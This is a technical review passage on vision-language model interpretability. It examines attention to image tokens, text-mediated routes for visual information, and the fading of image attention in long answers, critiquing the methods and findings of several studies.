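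This test compares words within the same model and uses total attention, so differences in question length can't produce the result. Redundancy probably weakens the measured link between image share and grounding. In "a dog catching a ___ in the park", the model may predict "frisbee" from the rest of the caption even if it originally used the image to produce that word. The test would then count the word as not grounded despite its high image share.

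The type of word could still explain much of the relationship. Articles and prepositions probably have low image shares, and they would rarely change because grammar often determines them. Nouns and colors would have higher image shares and change more often. The plot would look the same if the image share only separated "frisbee" from "the", but the share couldn't then be used to determine whether a particular noun came from the picture. Repeating the comparison among nouns alone would test this. Vectors of zeros are also unusual input, so some words may have changed because of the disruption rather than the missing image information.

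Lee and colleagues used the finding to build VIG-Sampler, which fills in positions with high image attention earlier and avoids choosing positions with similar image-attention patterns together. Despite its name, it doesn't use Visual Information Gain. When the model LaViDa filled in two words per step, the full method raised the COCO captioning score from 100.2 to 106.2. Favoring high image attention without the similarity rule raised it only to 101.5. Total attention on the image therefore helped in choosing the order, but most of the improvement depended on how that attention was distributed.

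The diffusion result doesn't directly contradict the bucket result, because it compares words within captions by total attention, while the bucket result compares exam questions by attention per token. The diffusion models also lack LLaVA's causal mask, so their results may not apply to LLaVA.

### A theorem about attention and causal effect

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CausalPrune*, claim to prove that attention is a biased estimate of causal importance. Their aim is to discard image tokens that a model doesn't need. They define the importance of image token $v_i$ as the size of the change in the model's output scores $Y$ when they mask that token:

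$$\mathrm{CTIS}(v_i) = \bigl\|\,\bar{Y}_{\text{kept}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{masked}}\,\bigr\|$$

Here $\bar{Y}_{\text{kept}}$ is the expected output when the token has its actual vector, and $\bar{Y}_{\text{masked}}$ is the expected output when the researcher masks it. If $A_i$ is the average attention that text tokens give to image token $i$ in some layer, the theorem states

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i] = \mathrm{CTIS}(v_i) + \sum_{k \neq i} \beta_{ik}\,\mathrm{Cov}(v_i, v_k)$$

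The last term is the bias. The coefficient $\beta_{ik}$ measures how much the attention on token $i$ depends on its covariance with token $k$. In the paper's example, a model that has to name the color of a car on a beach attends to the sand because cars and beaches often appear together in training. All the image tokens come from the same picture, so they are correlated and the bias is generally not zero.

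The equation can't be true in general. Doubling the weights of the model's final step would double all the output scores, and therefore CTIS, but would leave the attention weights, the covariances and the $\beta_{ik}$ unchanged. The two sides could be equal both before and after the doubling only if CTIS were zero. The proof expands the softmax into a series and derives a term that depends on the covariances, but the CTIS term appears in the last line without being derived.

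The paper also relies on three assumptions. The loss must be smooth, so that gradients can approximate the effect of masking a token. Causal effects must not cancel exactly. Holding the text fixed must remove the confounding between image tokens. The third assumption doesn't fit the paper's causal diagram, where the confounding path runs from one image token back to the shared picture, then through another image token to the output. Holding the text fixed can't block this path because it doesn't go through the text. Holding the other image tokens fixed would block it, and masking one token in an otherwise unchanged prompt already does that.

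The theorem therefore adds little to the case against attention as a causal measure, although its conclusion that attention and causal effect can differ is right. The experiments are more informative. With 128 of 1,296 image tokens left in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, CausalPrune averaged 73.9 and FastV, which chooses tokens by attention, averaged 66.2. With 512 tokens, the scores were 81.9 and 81.1. Some of the difference may come from timing, since CausalPrune discards tokens gradually at several depths and FastV discards them after one early layer.

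Image patches are often redundant, so masking any one of them might not change the answer even if masking all of them would. Even perfect estimates of each token's effect therefore wouldn't give the effect of the whole image.

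## Image information that reaches the answer through text tokens

When a vision-language model answers "What color is the banana?" from a photograph, the color can reach the last prompt token in two ways. In the direct route, the last token copies it from the image tokens. In the text-mediated route, a question token such as "banana" first copies it from the image tokens, and the last token then copies it from the question token.

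An image share measured at the last prompt token counts only that token's direct attention to image tokens. If the last token puts 0.05 of its attention weight on the image and 0.60 on "banana", the image share is 5 percent, even if the color information it reads from "banana" came entirely from the photograph.

### Question tokens that contain image information

Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, asked InternVL2-76B to describe 80 photographs from COCO. The request's tokens made up less than 5 percent of the input but received over 60 percent of the attention. When the researchers stopped the generated tokens from attending to the image, the descriptions still had an F1 score of 0.4, so the model must have got a good deal of information about the picture from text tokens. A request such as "describe the image" names no object, so the model can evidently store information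 about a picture in words that have little to do with what it shows.

When they instead stopped the request's tokens from attending to the image, the score was 0, even though the generated tokens could still attend to the image directly. Either the direct route doesn't work in this model without the route through the request's tokens, or the block disrupted those tokens in some more general way.

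Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, looked for the layers where this transfer happens. They used four LLaVA models and six types of question from GQA, keeping only questions that the model answered correctly. They blocked attention in nine neighboring layers at a time and measured the relative change in the answer's probability. These are the main results for LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers:

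- Blocking attention from the last prompt token to the image had little effect.
- Blocking attention from the last prompt token to the question lowered the probability by up to about 30 percent, mainly in the middle layers.
- Blocking attention from the question to the image lowered it by about 60 percent on average in the first few layers. Around layer 10, there was a second drop of about 21 percent on four of the six question types.

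The first drop came mostly from patches that did not contain the objects in the question, and the second mostly from patches that did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole image and then the details relevant to the question.

The second drop is good evidence for the text-mediated route, because it depended on the relevant part of the picture. The first is less clear, because the *VisiPruner* experiments suggest that the first layers of the smaller LLaVA-1.5-7B mainly need some image token to attend to. Part of the 60 percent may therefore come from removing a place for spare attention to go, not from losing information about the picture.

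### Which route the model uses

Knockout experiments had led to different conclusions about how image information reaches the answer. Zhang and colleagues found the route through text tokens in all their tasks, while Neo and colleagues found that object recognition got worse when the last token couldn't attend to the image. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, point out that a knockout tests whether a model can answer without a route, not whether it normally uses that route.

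To test normal use, they took pairs of images with different correct answers to the same question. They ran the model on one image but, in every layer, replaced the question tokens' vectors with those from the run on the other image. For example, the image tokens might represent a circle while the question tokens contained whatever information they had taken from a picture of a square. An answer of "square" would mean that the model had relied on the question tokens.

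The main experiments used Qwen3-VL-4B and three tasks: naming an object, saying where one object is in relation to another, and saying where an object is in the image. The images were either photographs or simple drawings of colored shapes. For the two spatial tasks, the second photograph was a mirror image of the first, so that "left" became "right". This is how often the answer followed the question tokens:

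| Task | Drawings | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Object recognition | 0% | 3% |
| Spatial relations | 98% | 91% |
| Localization | 0% | 90% |

The model recognized objects through the direct route and judged spatial relations through the text-mediated one. The route for localization depended on the images. Salazar and colleagues suggest that in a photograph with several objects, the model may first have to find the one the question asks about. The 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL showed the same pattern, but the 4-billion-parameter model's recognition result for photographs rests on only 61 pairs.

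The results for spatial relations show that low image attention at the answer position doesn't mean low reliance on the image. The model answered 85 percent of the relation questions correctly with photographs but only 26 percent with a black image, so its answers depended on the pictures. Yet the last token got most of the relevant information from text tokens.

The wording of the prompt can also change the route. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers ("Answer only with circle, square, star, triangle"), swapping the question tokens' vectors in the middle layers had a substantial effect on recognition. Rewording the question without listing the answers did not change the main route. Recognition was nearly perfect with or without the list, so adding the list might change the image share at the last token even though the model needed the picture just as much.

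As in the clinical study, the swaps show only which source determines the answer when the two conflict. The other source may still contribute when they agree. Suppose the correct answer leads the alternative by 10 in log-odds, with 7 from the image tokens and 3 from the question tokens. Swapping the question tokens' vectors changes the 3 to −3 and reduces the lead to 4. The alternative's probability is then only about 2 percent, so the question tokens would appear to have almost no effect, even though they provided 30 percent of the original lead.

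Salazar and colleagues also used only pairs where the model answered both images correctly, and image information may take a different route when the model answers wrongly. Gupta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Fail?*, link failures on multi-step relation questions in GQA to direct attention from the answer position to the relevant object in late layers. They studied Qwen2.5-VL-3B and blocked this attention one layer at a time while leaving the indirect paths open, which measures what direct attention adds at each layer but not how much object information reaches the answer in total.

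### What happens when a route is blocked

Salazar and colleagues next tested whether the question tokens could supply the answer alone. They gave Qwen3-VL-4B an image of random noise, but replaced the question tokens' vectors with those from a run on the real picture. They also ran knockouts in all layers at once. The last three columns give the change in accuracy in percentage points:

| Task and images | Accuracy with noise image and original question vectors | Last token can't attend to image | Question can't attend to image | Last token can't attend to question |
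|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, drawings | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Recognition, photographs | 81.9% | +1.4 | −2.7 | +2.1 |
| Relations, drawings | 100% | 0.0 | −10.5 | 0.0 |
| Relations, photographs | 94.9% | −1.5 | −34.9 | −1.5 |
| Localization, drawings | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Localization, photographs | 95.8% | +3.6 | −18.3 | −1.6 |

In the swap experiment, the model did not use the question tokens' information about the drawn shapes. But when the image was noise, that information was enough for the model to name every shape correctly. Salazar and colleagues conclude that the route through text tokens works as a fallback. This explains why stopping the last token from attending to the image did not hurt recognition, even though the model normally used the direct route for that task.

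The 100 percent for localization in drawings is less impressive because the researchers took the most probable of four allowed words as the model's answer. Without that restriction, the model's top word was "center" for 399 of the 400 drawings, although no shape was in the center. With the real drawings, it was "center" for 184. The question tokens contained enough information for the model to rank the four directions correctly, but not enough for it to produce a normal answer.

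A knockout can therefore have no effect even if the model normally uses the blocked route. In another example, involving relations in photographs, swapped-in vectors for the question tokens determined 91 percent of the answers, but stopping the last token from attending to the question lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points.

Given that second result, the last token must have received information about the question from somewhere other than the question tokens. Without it, the model couldn't determine which animal's position to give, the dog's or the cat's. The most likely source is the formatting tokens at the end of the prompt, such as the marker that opens the model's turn. The knockouts didn't block these tokens, which come after both the image and the question and so could pass on information from either.

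The formatting tokens also make it hard to tell whether the direct route can replace the text-mediated one. When the question tokens couldn't attend to the drawings, the model still answered 89.5 percent of relation questions correctly, compared with 25 percent when it was given a black image. It may have switched to the direct route, or the formatting tokens may have carried the information. The evidence therefore supports a fallback only from the direct route to the text-mediated one.

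Many of the attention studies use LLaVA-1.5-7B. When its question tokens couldn't attend to the image, its accuracy at recognizing drawn shapes fell by 75.5 points to 24.5 percent, the same as with no image. The same knockout didn't lower accuracy in Qwen3-VL-4B or InternVL3.5-4B. Yet the swap results reported by Salazar and colleagues suggest that LLaVA should recognize shapes directly too, because they are broadly similar in all three models, with LLaVA's localization the one notable exception.

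The two results are hard to reconcile. LLaVA's question tokens may need to attend to something at the image positions to work normally, as the *VisiPruner* results suggest, or the swaps may have missed a contribution from the question tokens. Either way, a fallback that works in Qwen may not work in LLaVA.

### Video information in the answer options

Testa, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *From Vision to Language*, used prompts that contained a video, an instruction to choose the correct description, and two descriptions in Italian. The descriptions differed in one detail, such as whether a girl was upset because of a cockroach or a loud noise. They compared the probabilities that Qwen2.5-VL-7B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B gave to the two descriptions as responses, then blocked attention from different parts of the text to the video in all layers.

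These are the results for the 1,600 spatial and 1,600 causal pairs, again as changes in accuracy in percentage points:

| | Qwen, spatial | Qwen, causal | LLaVA-OneVision, spatial | LLaVA-OneVision, causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction can't attend to video | +0.1 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Option A can't attend to video | −5.0 | −7.9 | −7.9 | −8.8 |
| Option B can't attend to video | −2.6 | −4.9 | −6.5 | −8.5 |
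| Instruction and both options can't | −11.8 | −15.5 | −10.6 | −12.6 |
| Response can't attend to video | −0.4 | +0.3 | −1.4 | +0.2 |
| No video at all | −13 | −19 | −13 | −15 |

Blocking the instruction and both options lowered accuracy almost as much as removing the video, although the response tokens could still attend to the video. Most of the useful information evidently reached the response through the options. This fits Salazar and colleagues' finding that recognition depends more on text tokens when the answers are listed. An option that comes after the image can carry information from the image about whether that option is correct.

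Within the options, Testa and colleagues found that nouns were consistently among the words most affected by losing access to the video. Verbs mattered more for questions about the order of events than for other types of questions. But an option often has more nouns than verbs, and blocking more tokens removes more attention, so the number of words could explain part of the difference. The results on event order are also hard to interpret because both models scored below chance, at 43 and 44 percent. On pairs that used the word "while", they scored 13 and 17 percent even with the video.

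Testa and colleagues conclude that the information doesn't pass directly from the video to the response. The small changes in accuracy don't establish this, and they also hide changes in individual answers. In Qwen, stopping the response from attending to the video changed 8.4 percent of the spatial answers, or about 134 of 1,600. Accuracy barely moved because about 70 answers went from right to wrong and 64 from wrong to right. Direct attention to the video affected those answers, even if it didn't improve them on balance.

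The task may also favor video information that reaches the answer through text tokens. Each response repeated an option from the prompt word for word, so the model could copy it from tokens that had already attended to the video. The model could not do this if it had to describe the video in its own words.

### How deep the image tokens are needed

If text tokens collect enough information from the image, the model should be able to answer without the image tokens in later layers. Wu, Lin and colleagues found that this was largely true of LLaVA-1.5-7B on GQA. In *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?*, Ghosh, Babu and Agarwal (2026) tested how this depends on the kind of answer, using LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL models. They removed every image token after a chosen layer, so the image share in all later layers was zero.

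Removing the image tokens earlier in the model lowered performance by an amount that depended on the task. Multiple-choice questions with a one-token answer were the least affected. Accuracy fell more when the model had to give both the option's label and its full text. Captions got much worse after early removal and approached their normal quality only when the image tokens stayed until late in the model.

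One plausible reason is that a question specifies which detail is needed. The tokens of "What color is the banana?" can collect the color early on, and the model then no longer needs the image. A caption may mention dozens of details, and the tokens of "describe the image" may not contain them all. Ghosh and colleagues also point out that a model writing a caption uses visual information again at each new token.

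The scoring probably exaggerates the difference, though. A model that has lost the image can still guess some multiple-choice answers correctly. If each token of a ten-token answer has a 97 percent chance of staying the same, independently of the others, the whole answer stays the same only 74 percent of the time. Ghosh and colleagues scored captions by their similarity to those of the unmodified model, so a different but accurate caption would lose points.

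They also tested whether later layers change the image tokens in ways that matter. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, they replaced the image tokens' vectors in a later layer with those from an earlier one, and the captions kept nearly the same meaning. When they did the same with text tokens, the captions changed more as the gap between the layers grew. The image tokens' content thus seems to be set in early layers, but the model may still need to read it in late layers to produce a caption.

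Models can partly learn to work without image tokens in their later layers. Ghosh and colleagues removed the image tokens at different depths in LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, then trained the models to imitate their unmodified versions. Captioning recovered substantially at most depths, while reading values from charts recovered less, especially after early removal. A task may therefore not require late image tokens, even if removing them harms the model.

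The same low image share in late layers can matter more for a caption than for a one-word answer, because by then the model may have all the image information it needs for one word but not for a caption.

### Whether a wider measure solves the problem

One correction is to measure attention to the image from the question tokens as well as from the last token. If "banana" attends strongly to the peel in the middle layers, this measure would detect it. It would probably need a separate value for each question token, because an average could hide a single word that attends strongly to the image.

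But information that reaches a question token doesn't necessarily affect the answer. In Salazar and colleagues' experiments, the question tokens contained enough information to identify every drawn shape, yet swapping that information changed none of the 200 answers tested. Attention from the question to the image would have indicated only that the model collected the information.

There is also no obvious way to combine the two shares. If the question tokens put 0.30 of their attention on the image and the last token puts 0.05 there, adding the shares could count the same information twice, and averaging them would treat the question tokens and the last token as equally important. Attention rollout avoids both problems by counting a question token's image information only to the extent that later positions attend to that token. Whether rollout divides the total correctly between the two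 routes doesn't matter much for measuring total reliance on the image.

A more basic problem is that a question token's vector contains several kinds of information at once. Leaving out normalization, write the vector for "banana" as $x_t = w_t + m_t$, where $m_t$ comes from the picture and $w_t$ comes from the word and the model's training. If the last prompt token $n$ attends to "banana" with weight $\alpha_{nt}$, the head copies

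$$\alpha_{nt}\,(w_t + m_t)\,W_V$$

The weight $\alpha_{nt}$ applies equally to both parts. If the photograph shows a yellow banana, $m_t$ may contain "yellow" because the peel is yellow, and $w_t$ may contain it because bananas are usually yellow. The attention weights would be the same whichever part determined the answer, so tracing them through more layers can't show which one did.

Methods that also trace the vectors, such as VTRACE, can do better, but even VTRACE measures how much the image matters overall by removing the image and the text.

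The drawings made by Salazar and colleagues would be a good test for any measure of total reliance on the image. In all three tasks, Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy was 100 percent with the drawings and about 25 percent with a black image, so it depended on the image to a similar extent whichever route the image information took to the answer. The measure should therefore give similar values for all three tasks. If it gave a much lower value for spatial relations than for recognition, it would still be measuring the route rather than total reliance.

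## The decline of image attention during long answers

Many models now write several hundred words of reasoning before they answer, and their attention to the image falls as they write. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this visual forgetting in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They argue that after writing a long text, a model bases its next step on that text instead of the image, and can keep building on a mistake that rechecking the image would have corrected. The term therefore covers both the measured fall in image attention and the claim that the model stops using the image and makes errors as a result.

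Sun and colleagues studied QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model from the Qwen team. An eighth of the way through its reasoning, the model still attended clearly to the image. After that, the share of attention going to the image fell, with some fluctuation between layers. Attention maps from one middle layer show little attention to the image after about 20 percent of the tokens.

Sammani and Deligiannis found a similar decline in eight models with 2 to 38 billion parameters, on four benchmarks: WeMath (mathematics), LogicVista (logic puzzles), MMStar (perception and reasoning) and HallusionBench (yes-or-no questions designed to provoke errors). For each generated token, they averaged the image share over all layers and heads. This average peaked within the first few tens of tokens and then fell steadily, while attention to the answer so far kept rising. The highest image share of any single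 head also fell, so the decline isn't limited to heads that rarely attend to the image.

The curves include every token position that at least 20 percent of the answers reach, so the later parts come only from longer answers. If questions with long answers drew less image attention from the start, the average would fall even if image attention stayed level within each answer. That can't explain the early part of the decline, because nearly all the answers reach those positions.

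The link between this decline and errors is weaker, because image attention also declines where accuracy improves. In *On Test-Time Scaling for Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and Deligiannis (2026) asked models to reason step by step. On RealWorldQA, a test of perception, this lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 70.2 to 65.9 percent and Qwen3-VL-4B's from 71.8 to 69.8 percent. They say that models given more room to reason than they need lose focus and accumulate errors, and they cite the decline in image attention as support. But image attention also declines on WeMath, where the same instruction raised Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy from 58.2 to 71.6 percent.

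### Removing the image partway through

Sun and colleagues tested whether the model still needed the image by removing it during the reasoning. They first excluded the 30.9 percent of questions in MathVista, a mathematics benchmark, that QVQ could answer without the image. They then divided each reasoning text into eight parts, kept the text up to a chosen part, and had the model finish without the image.

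Removing the image halfway through the answer lowered accuracy from 43.1 to 40.9 percent, while removing it early lowered accuracy by about 20 points. The researchers conclude that the model relies too much on its own text in the second half of the answer.

The small drop suggests that the model hardly needed the image by then, but not that it relied on its text more than it should have. If the model writes in the first half of its reasoning that a right triangle has legs of 3 and 4, it can work out the third side without the drawing. Some texts may also have contained the answer by the halfway point.

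The way Sun and colleagues removed the image makes this explanation more likely. They also cleared the stored keys and values, so the model had to process its own text again without the image, and the text tokens' vectors could no longer contain anything copied from the image tokens. The words in the first half of the answer were therefore enough to keep accuracy almost unchanged.

Sammani and Deligiannis ran a different version of the test. They deleted the image tokens' keys and values after a set number of generated tokens but kept those of the text tokens, which the model had computed with the image present. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, for the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL:

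| Image removed after | WeMath, 8B | LogicVista, 8B | LogicVista, 32B | HallusionBench, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 72.3 | 50.9 | 51.6 | 73.8 |
| 50 tokens | 64.6 | 34.4 | 27.9 | 73.9 |
| 100 tokens | 69.9 | 42.9 | 35.5 | 73.6 |
| 200 tokens | 71.7 | 49.1 | 46.0 | 73.9 |
| 300 tokens | 72.0 | 50.7 | 47.5 | 73.8 |

Removing the image after 200 tokens left accuracy close to normal in most cases. This is partly because removing the image can't affect an answer that has already ended. Qwen3-VL-4B's answers on HallusionBench averaged 109 tokens, so most of them had probably ended before the later cutoffs. Reporting accuracy only for the answers still running at each cutoff would avoid this problem.

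Removing the image after 300 tokens still lowered Qwen3-VL-32B's accuracy on LogicVista by 4 points. Its image attention had declined by then, like that of the other models, but some of its answers evidently still depended on the image.

Removing the video after 50 tokens reduced some models' accuracy on MVBench, so Sammani and Deligiannis's claim that it doesn't reduce accuracy is also too general. The 4-billion-parameter model fell from 52.5 to 48.5 percent and the 32-billion-parameter model from 68.0 to 62.5 percent, while the 2- and 8-billion-parameter models lost no accuracy.

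### Three readings of the decline

The term "visual forgetting" implies neglect, meaning the model still needs the image but no longer uses it. The decline could also be dilution, where the image's share of attention falls simply because the answer adds tokens. Or the model may have already written down the facts it needs and can work from its own text.

Dilution, the spread of attention over more tokens as the answer grows, explains why the share of attention on image tokens falls. It can happen while the model is also neglecting the image or relying on facts it has already written in its answer. Dilution doesn't show whether the model still needs the image.

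Removing the image late in an answer can't easily show whether the model is neglecting the image or has already written down the facts it needs from it, because the effect should be small in either case. It is more informative to remove the image after the answer has begun but before the model has stated those facts. Accuracy should then fall if the model still has to read them from the image, but change little if the model is neglecting it.

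### Short answers and written reasoning

In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) ran this test and several others, mainly on Qwen2.5-VL-32B. They applied attention knockout from a chosen point, keeping everything the model had already computed, and measured the drop in accuracy.

The first experiment compared the model's direct answers with answers it gave after reasoning for up to 120 words. It used two counting tasks, one with drawings of colored shapes and one with photographs from the TallyQA dataset.

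For direct answers, accuracy fell when the question tokens couldn't attend to the image, but blocking the answer positions from attending to it had no observed effect. The question tokens had received the necessary image information by about layer 44 of 64 for the drawings and layer 24 for the photographs. These results fit the text-mediated route.

When the model reasoned first, blocking the image during the answer did lower accuracy. On one set of 50 drawings, accuracy fell by 24 or 28 points, depending on how the researchers ran the model. The loss was about two-thirds as large when the block started after 32 tokens as when it started after the first, and it was small when the block started after 64. With photographs, there was no loss when the block started after 32 tokens.

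The instruction to reason did not cause the loss by itself. In a control condition where the model received the same instruction but had to give its final answer first, blocking the image had no observed effect.

On the photographs, written reasoning made the model more dependent on the image but not more accurate. With the image blocked, the model did worse when it reasoned in writing than when it answered directly.

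These losses shrink over the answer, much as image attention does in other studies. But a model describing a picture also records more of its content as the answer gets longer, so a cutoff at token 32 or 64 can't separate the effect of the answer's length from the effect of what the model has already written about the picture.

### Supplying the facts as text

Osaka and colleagues next gave the model some of the facts in writing. For the drawings, they used three texts: a complete description that listed every object's color, shape and location but not the count, a partial description that left out the colors, and an unrelated text with as many tokens as the complete description.

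With the complete description, blocking the image did not change accuracy at any cutoff. With the partial description or the unrelated text, blocking the image at cutoffs up to 64 tokens reduced accuracy about as much as it did with no description, or more.

The unrelated text adds as many competing tokens as the complete description, so it could lower the image's share of attention by a similar amount. Yet the model still needed the image when given the unrelated text. Dilution by extra tokens may therefore explain a lower image share, but not why the model no longer needed the image when given the complete description.

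A two-turn version of the task distinguishes between an earlier answer that is merely correct and one that also contains the facts needed next. The researchers first asked the model which quarter of a drawing contained, for example, the only red triangle. They supplied the correct reply, "lower_right", and then asked how many blue objects were in the same quarter. The supplied reply doesn't give the colors of the other objects, which the model needs to answer the second question.

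Blocking the image during the second answer lowered accuracy, but the loss was close to zero when the supplied reply also listed the objects in that quarter by color and shape. A reply of the same length that gave only their shapes did not have this effect.

Osaka and colleagues also tested descriptions on questions about colors in GQA photographs. When the question tokens were cut off from the image, a complete description removed the loss, but it included the color the question asked for. When the question tokens could attend to the image, there was little loss to remove.

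In a second model, InternVL3-14B, descriptions had the same effect in the one-turn task, and so did the different replies in the two-turn task. The effects of the descriptions in the two-turn task were harder to tell apart.

### The same words with different access to the image

The text tokens' vectors may also contain image information, so they, like written facts, could replace the image. Osaka and colleagues tested this by holding the words fixed. They fed the first 64 tokens of the model's answer to the second question back into the model, and either let the question tokens attend to the image or blocked them from it. The model recomputed the vectors for the question and the 64 tokens, then continued freely. From token 65 on, it either kept its access to the image or lost it.

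They did this for 100 drawings, using answers that the model had originally written with and without the question's access to the image. The brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals:

| Question's access when the model wrote the 64 tokens | Question's access in the replay | Accuracy with image → image blocked | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Allowed | 87% → 81% | 6 [2, 11] |
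| Allowed | Blocked | 80% → 66% | 14 [8, 21] |
| | *Difference* | | 8 [1, 15] |
| Blocked | Allowed | 83% → 67% | 16 [8, 25] |
| Blocked | Blocked | 69% → 33% | 36 [26, 46] |
| | *Difference* | | 20 [9, 31] |

With the same 64 tokens of text, losing the image lowered the score by 8 or 20 points more when the question tokens had not been able to attend to it. So the visible text doesn't fully determine how much the model still depends on the image. The most natural explanation is that image information in the vectors of the question tokens, or of the 64 tokens, partly replaces direct access to the image, but the experiment doesn't identify which vectors matter.

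The 8-point difference is the weaker result because its interval almost reaches zero. The intervals also cover only variation from the choice of drawings, not variation between runs.

The table also offers some support for written-down facts. When the replay allowed the question's access, the loss was 6 points for text the model had originally written with that access and 16 points for text written without it. Some texts in the first group already stated the colors needed for the count, while none in the second group did. The two groups could also differ in other ways.

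The model could have reached 33 percent accuracy by always giving the same answer, because the correct count was 0, 1 or 2 about equally often. But in 43 of the 67 wrong answers, it claimed that the quarter contained only the object from the first question, so the 36-point loss is a poor measure of how much image information the text tokens had.

This result may be specific to the model. When InternVL3-14B wrote freely, the question's access to the image affected the loss at the start of the answer but not at later cutoffs. Osaka and colleagues have not established the fixed-text result for this model.

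### Before and after the model states the colors

To distinguish neglect of the image from reliance on facts already written in the answer, Osaka and colleagues set the cutoffs separately for each answer. Suppose the relevant quarter of the image contains a red triangle, a blue square and a red square, and the first question was about the triangle. The "before" cutoff comes just before the model first writes the color of either square. The "after" cutoff comes once the model has stated both colors or given a complete list that implies the right count.

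Blocking the image before this point lowered accuracy by 16.7 points, while blocking it afterwards changed accuracy by 0.0 points. When the question tokens also had no access to the image, accuracy fell by 29.0 points with the earlier block and 1.4 points with the later one.

The 16.7-point loss is evidence that the model still relied on the image while writing its answer. The net loss was 16 out of 96 answers, so many others stayed correct, perhaps because the question tokens already contained the color information.

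Only 85 of the answers reached the later cutoff, and comparing just those 85 gave the same pattern. With a sample this small, the true rate of change could be as high as about 4 percent even if none of the 85 answers changed.

Blocking the image could also have disrupted the model in some general way. Osaka and colleagues therefore ran an image-state swap at the same two stages. The second image was the same drawing with the objects in the relevant quarter recolored to change the correct count.

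Swapping the image tokens' keys and values before the model had stated the colors made it give the recolored drawing's count more often, but swapping them afterwards produced no observed increase. Recoloring an object in a different quarter reduced accuracy by only 1.2 points (interval −2.3 to 4.6), so the swap itself did not disrupt the answers much.

After stating the colors, the model kept to what it had written even though the image tokens now represented different colors. As with the swaps by Salazar and colleagues, the image could still contribute when it agrees with the text.

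Both experiments are consistent with the model having already written down what it needs, but they don't show that writing the colors caused the change. The "after" cutoff also comes later in the answer, when the model may have already settled on a count. The rule that located the cutoffs used the objects' true colors. The researchers developed this rule on the same drawings, and nobody independently checked its labels.

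The tests by stage also cover only Qwen2.5-VL-32B and drawings of colored shapes. The model had to keep its reasoning within 120 words, but attention to the image fades most in much longer reasoning. A model could still use the image properly at first and neglect it after the length tested here.

### Image attention that rises late in an answer

In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) found cases where image attention rises again near the end of an answer, so it does not always just fade with length. Their main task paired a photograph of a fruit with an unrelated arithmetic puzzle, and the model had to name the fruit and solve the puzzle using fixed wording. They tested two LLaVA-OneVision models and two Qwen2.5-VL models.

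The image share for each token was averaged over layers and heads, and the mean over all tokens and examples was then subtracted. In answers that named a fruit and then solved a puzzle, image attention peaked at the fruit's name and was low at the puzzle's answer. When the puzzle's answer was requested first, the peak moved to the end, where the fruit was named. In a task with two questions about the same chart, image attention rose for each answer.

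Dilution alone wouldn't make attention to the image rise late in an answer. However, these answers had at most 25 tokens in the fruit task and 128 in the chart task, so dilution had little time to build up.

The late peaks are also compatible with the steady decline that Sammani and Deligiannis found. They lined up answers by token number and averaged them. If image attention peaks at token 80 in one answer and at token 140 in another, averaging flattens both peaks. The average can therefore decline smoothly even if attention in individual answers doesn't.

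Gupta and colleagues then blocked the image at different tokens. They blocked either the current token only or all the text after the image, which also closes the text-mediated route. These are the percentages of fruits that the models named correctly:

| Where they blocked the image | LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 65.1 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.3 |
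| At the fruit's name, current token only | 6.4 | 33.4 | 36.1 | 46.7 |
| At the fruit's name, all text | 31.1 | 15.0 | 37.3 | 28.5 |
| At the words leading up to the name, all text | 69.1 | 70.9 | 65.5 | 69.5 |

Blocking the image at the name greatly reduced accuracy, while blocking it a few words earlier did not. In this task, image attention peaks where the model needs the image. This result does not support either neglect or dilution as a general explanation.

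In the two larger models, accuracy fell much further when the researchers blocked all the text, so some information about the fruit reached the answer through text tokens. The smallest model was an exception, because blocking only the current token made it more often answer that there was no fruit or name something from the arithmetic puzzle, such as "money".

Image attention was also high at the step after the fruit's name, when the model's latest input was "strawberry" and predicting the next word no longer required the photograph. Evidently, the word the model has just written can increase attention to the matching image tokens. So a peak doesn't always mean that the next word depends on the image.

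LLaVA-OneVision-7B did seem to neglect the image in another task, where a caption contradicted the photograph about how two objects were positioned and the model had to report both versions. It attended mainly to the text even while describing what the photograph showed, and it got both versions right only 21.3 percent of the time.

Gupta and colleagues then increased attention to the image at the first word of the photograph's version and to the text at the first word of the caption's version, which raised the score to 49.8 percent. The model must have had image information that it could have used but didn't, although the researchers also helped it by choosing the right source for each of those words. This neglect occurred at particular words in a short answer, so length didn't cause it.

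### What a later question needs

A model may be able to finish one answer without the image but need it for the next question. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Seen, Said, or Forgotten?*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Idefics3-8B in dialogues about a single photograph. They asked whether a program can safely discard the parts of an image that get little attention during the first question.

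For 200 dialogues, researchers divided each image into a 4-by-4 grid and measured how much attention each region received during the first question. They then made one region at a time unreadable and measured how much worse the model predicted the later answers. In Qwen, the rank correlation between a region's early attention and its later usefulness was −0.10, with an interval from −0.15 to −0.05. In Idefics, it was −0.26.

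Keeping the image regions with the most attention worked worse than keeping random ones, although keeping the regions whose removal did the most damage worked clearly better than random. Attention was a poor guide to these useful regions partly because it followed position. In 152 of the 200 dialogues, Qwen attended most to the first region in the sequence, and the most attended position usually stayed the same when the researchers flipped the image.

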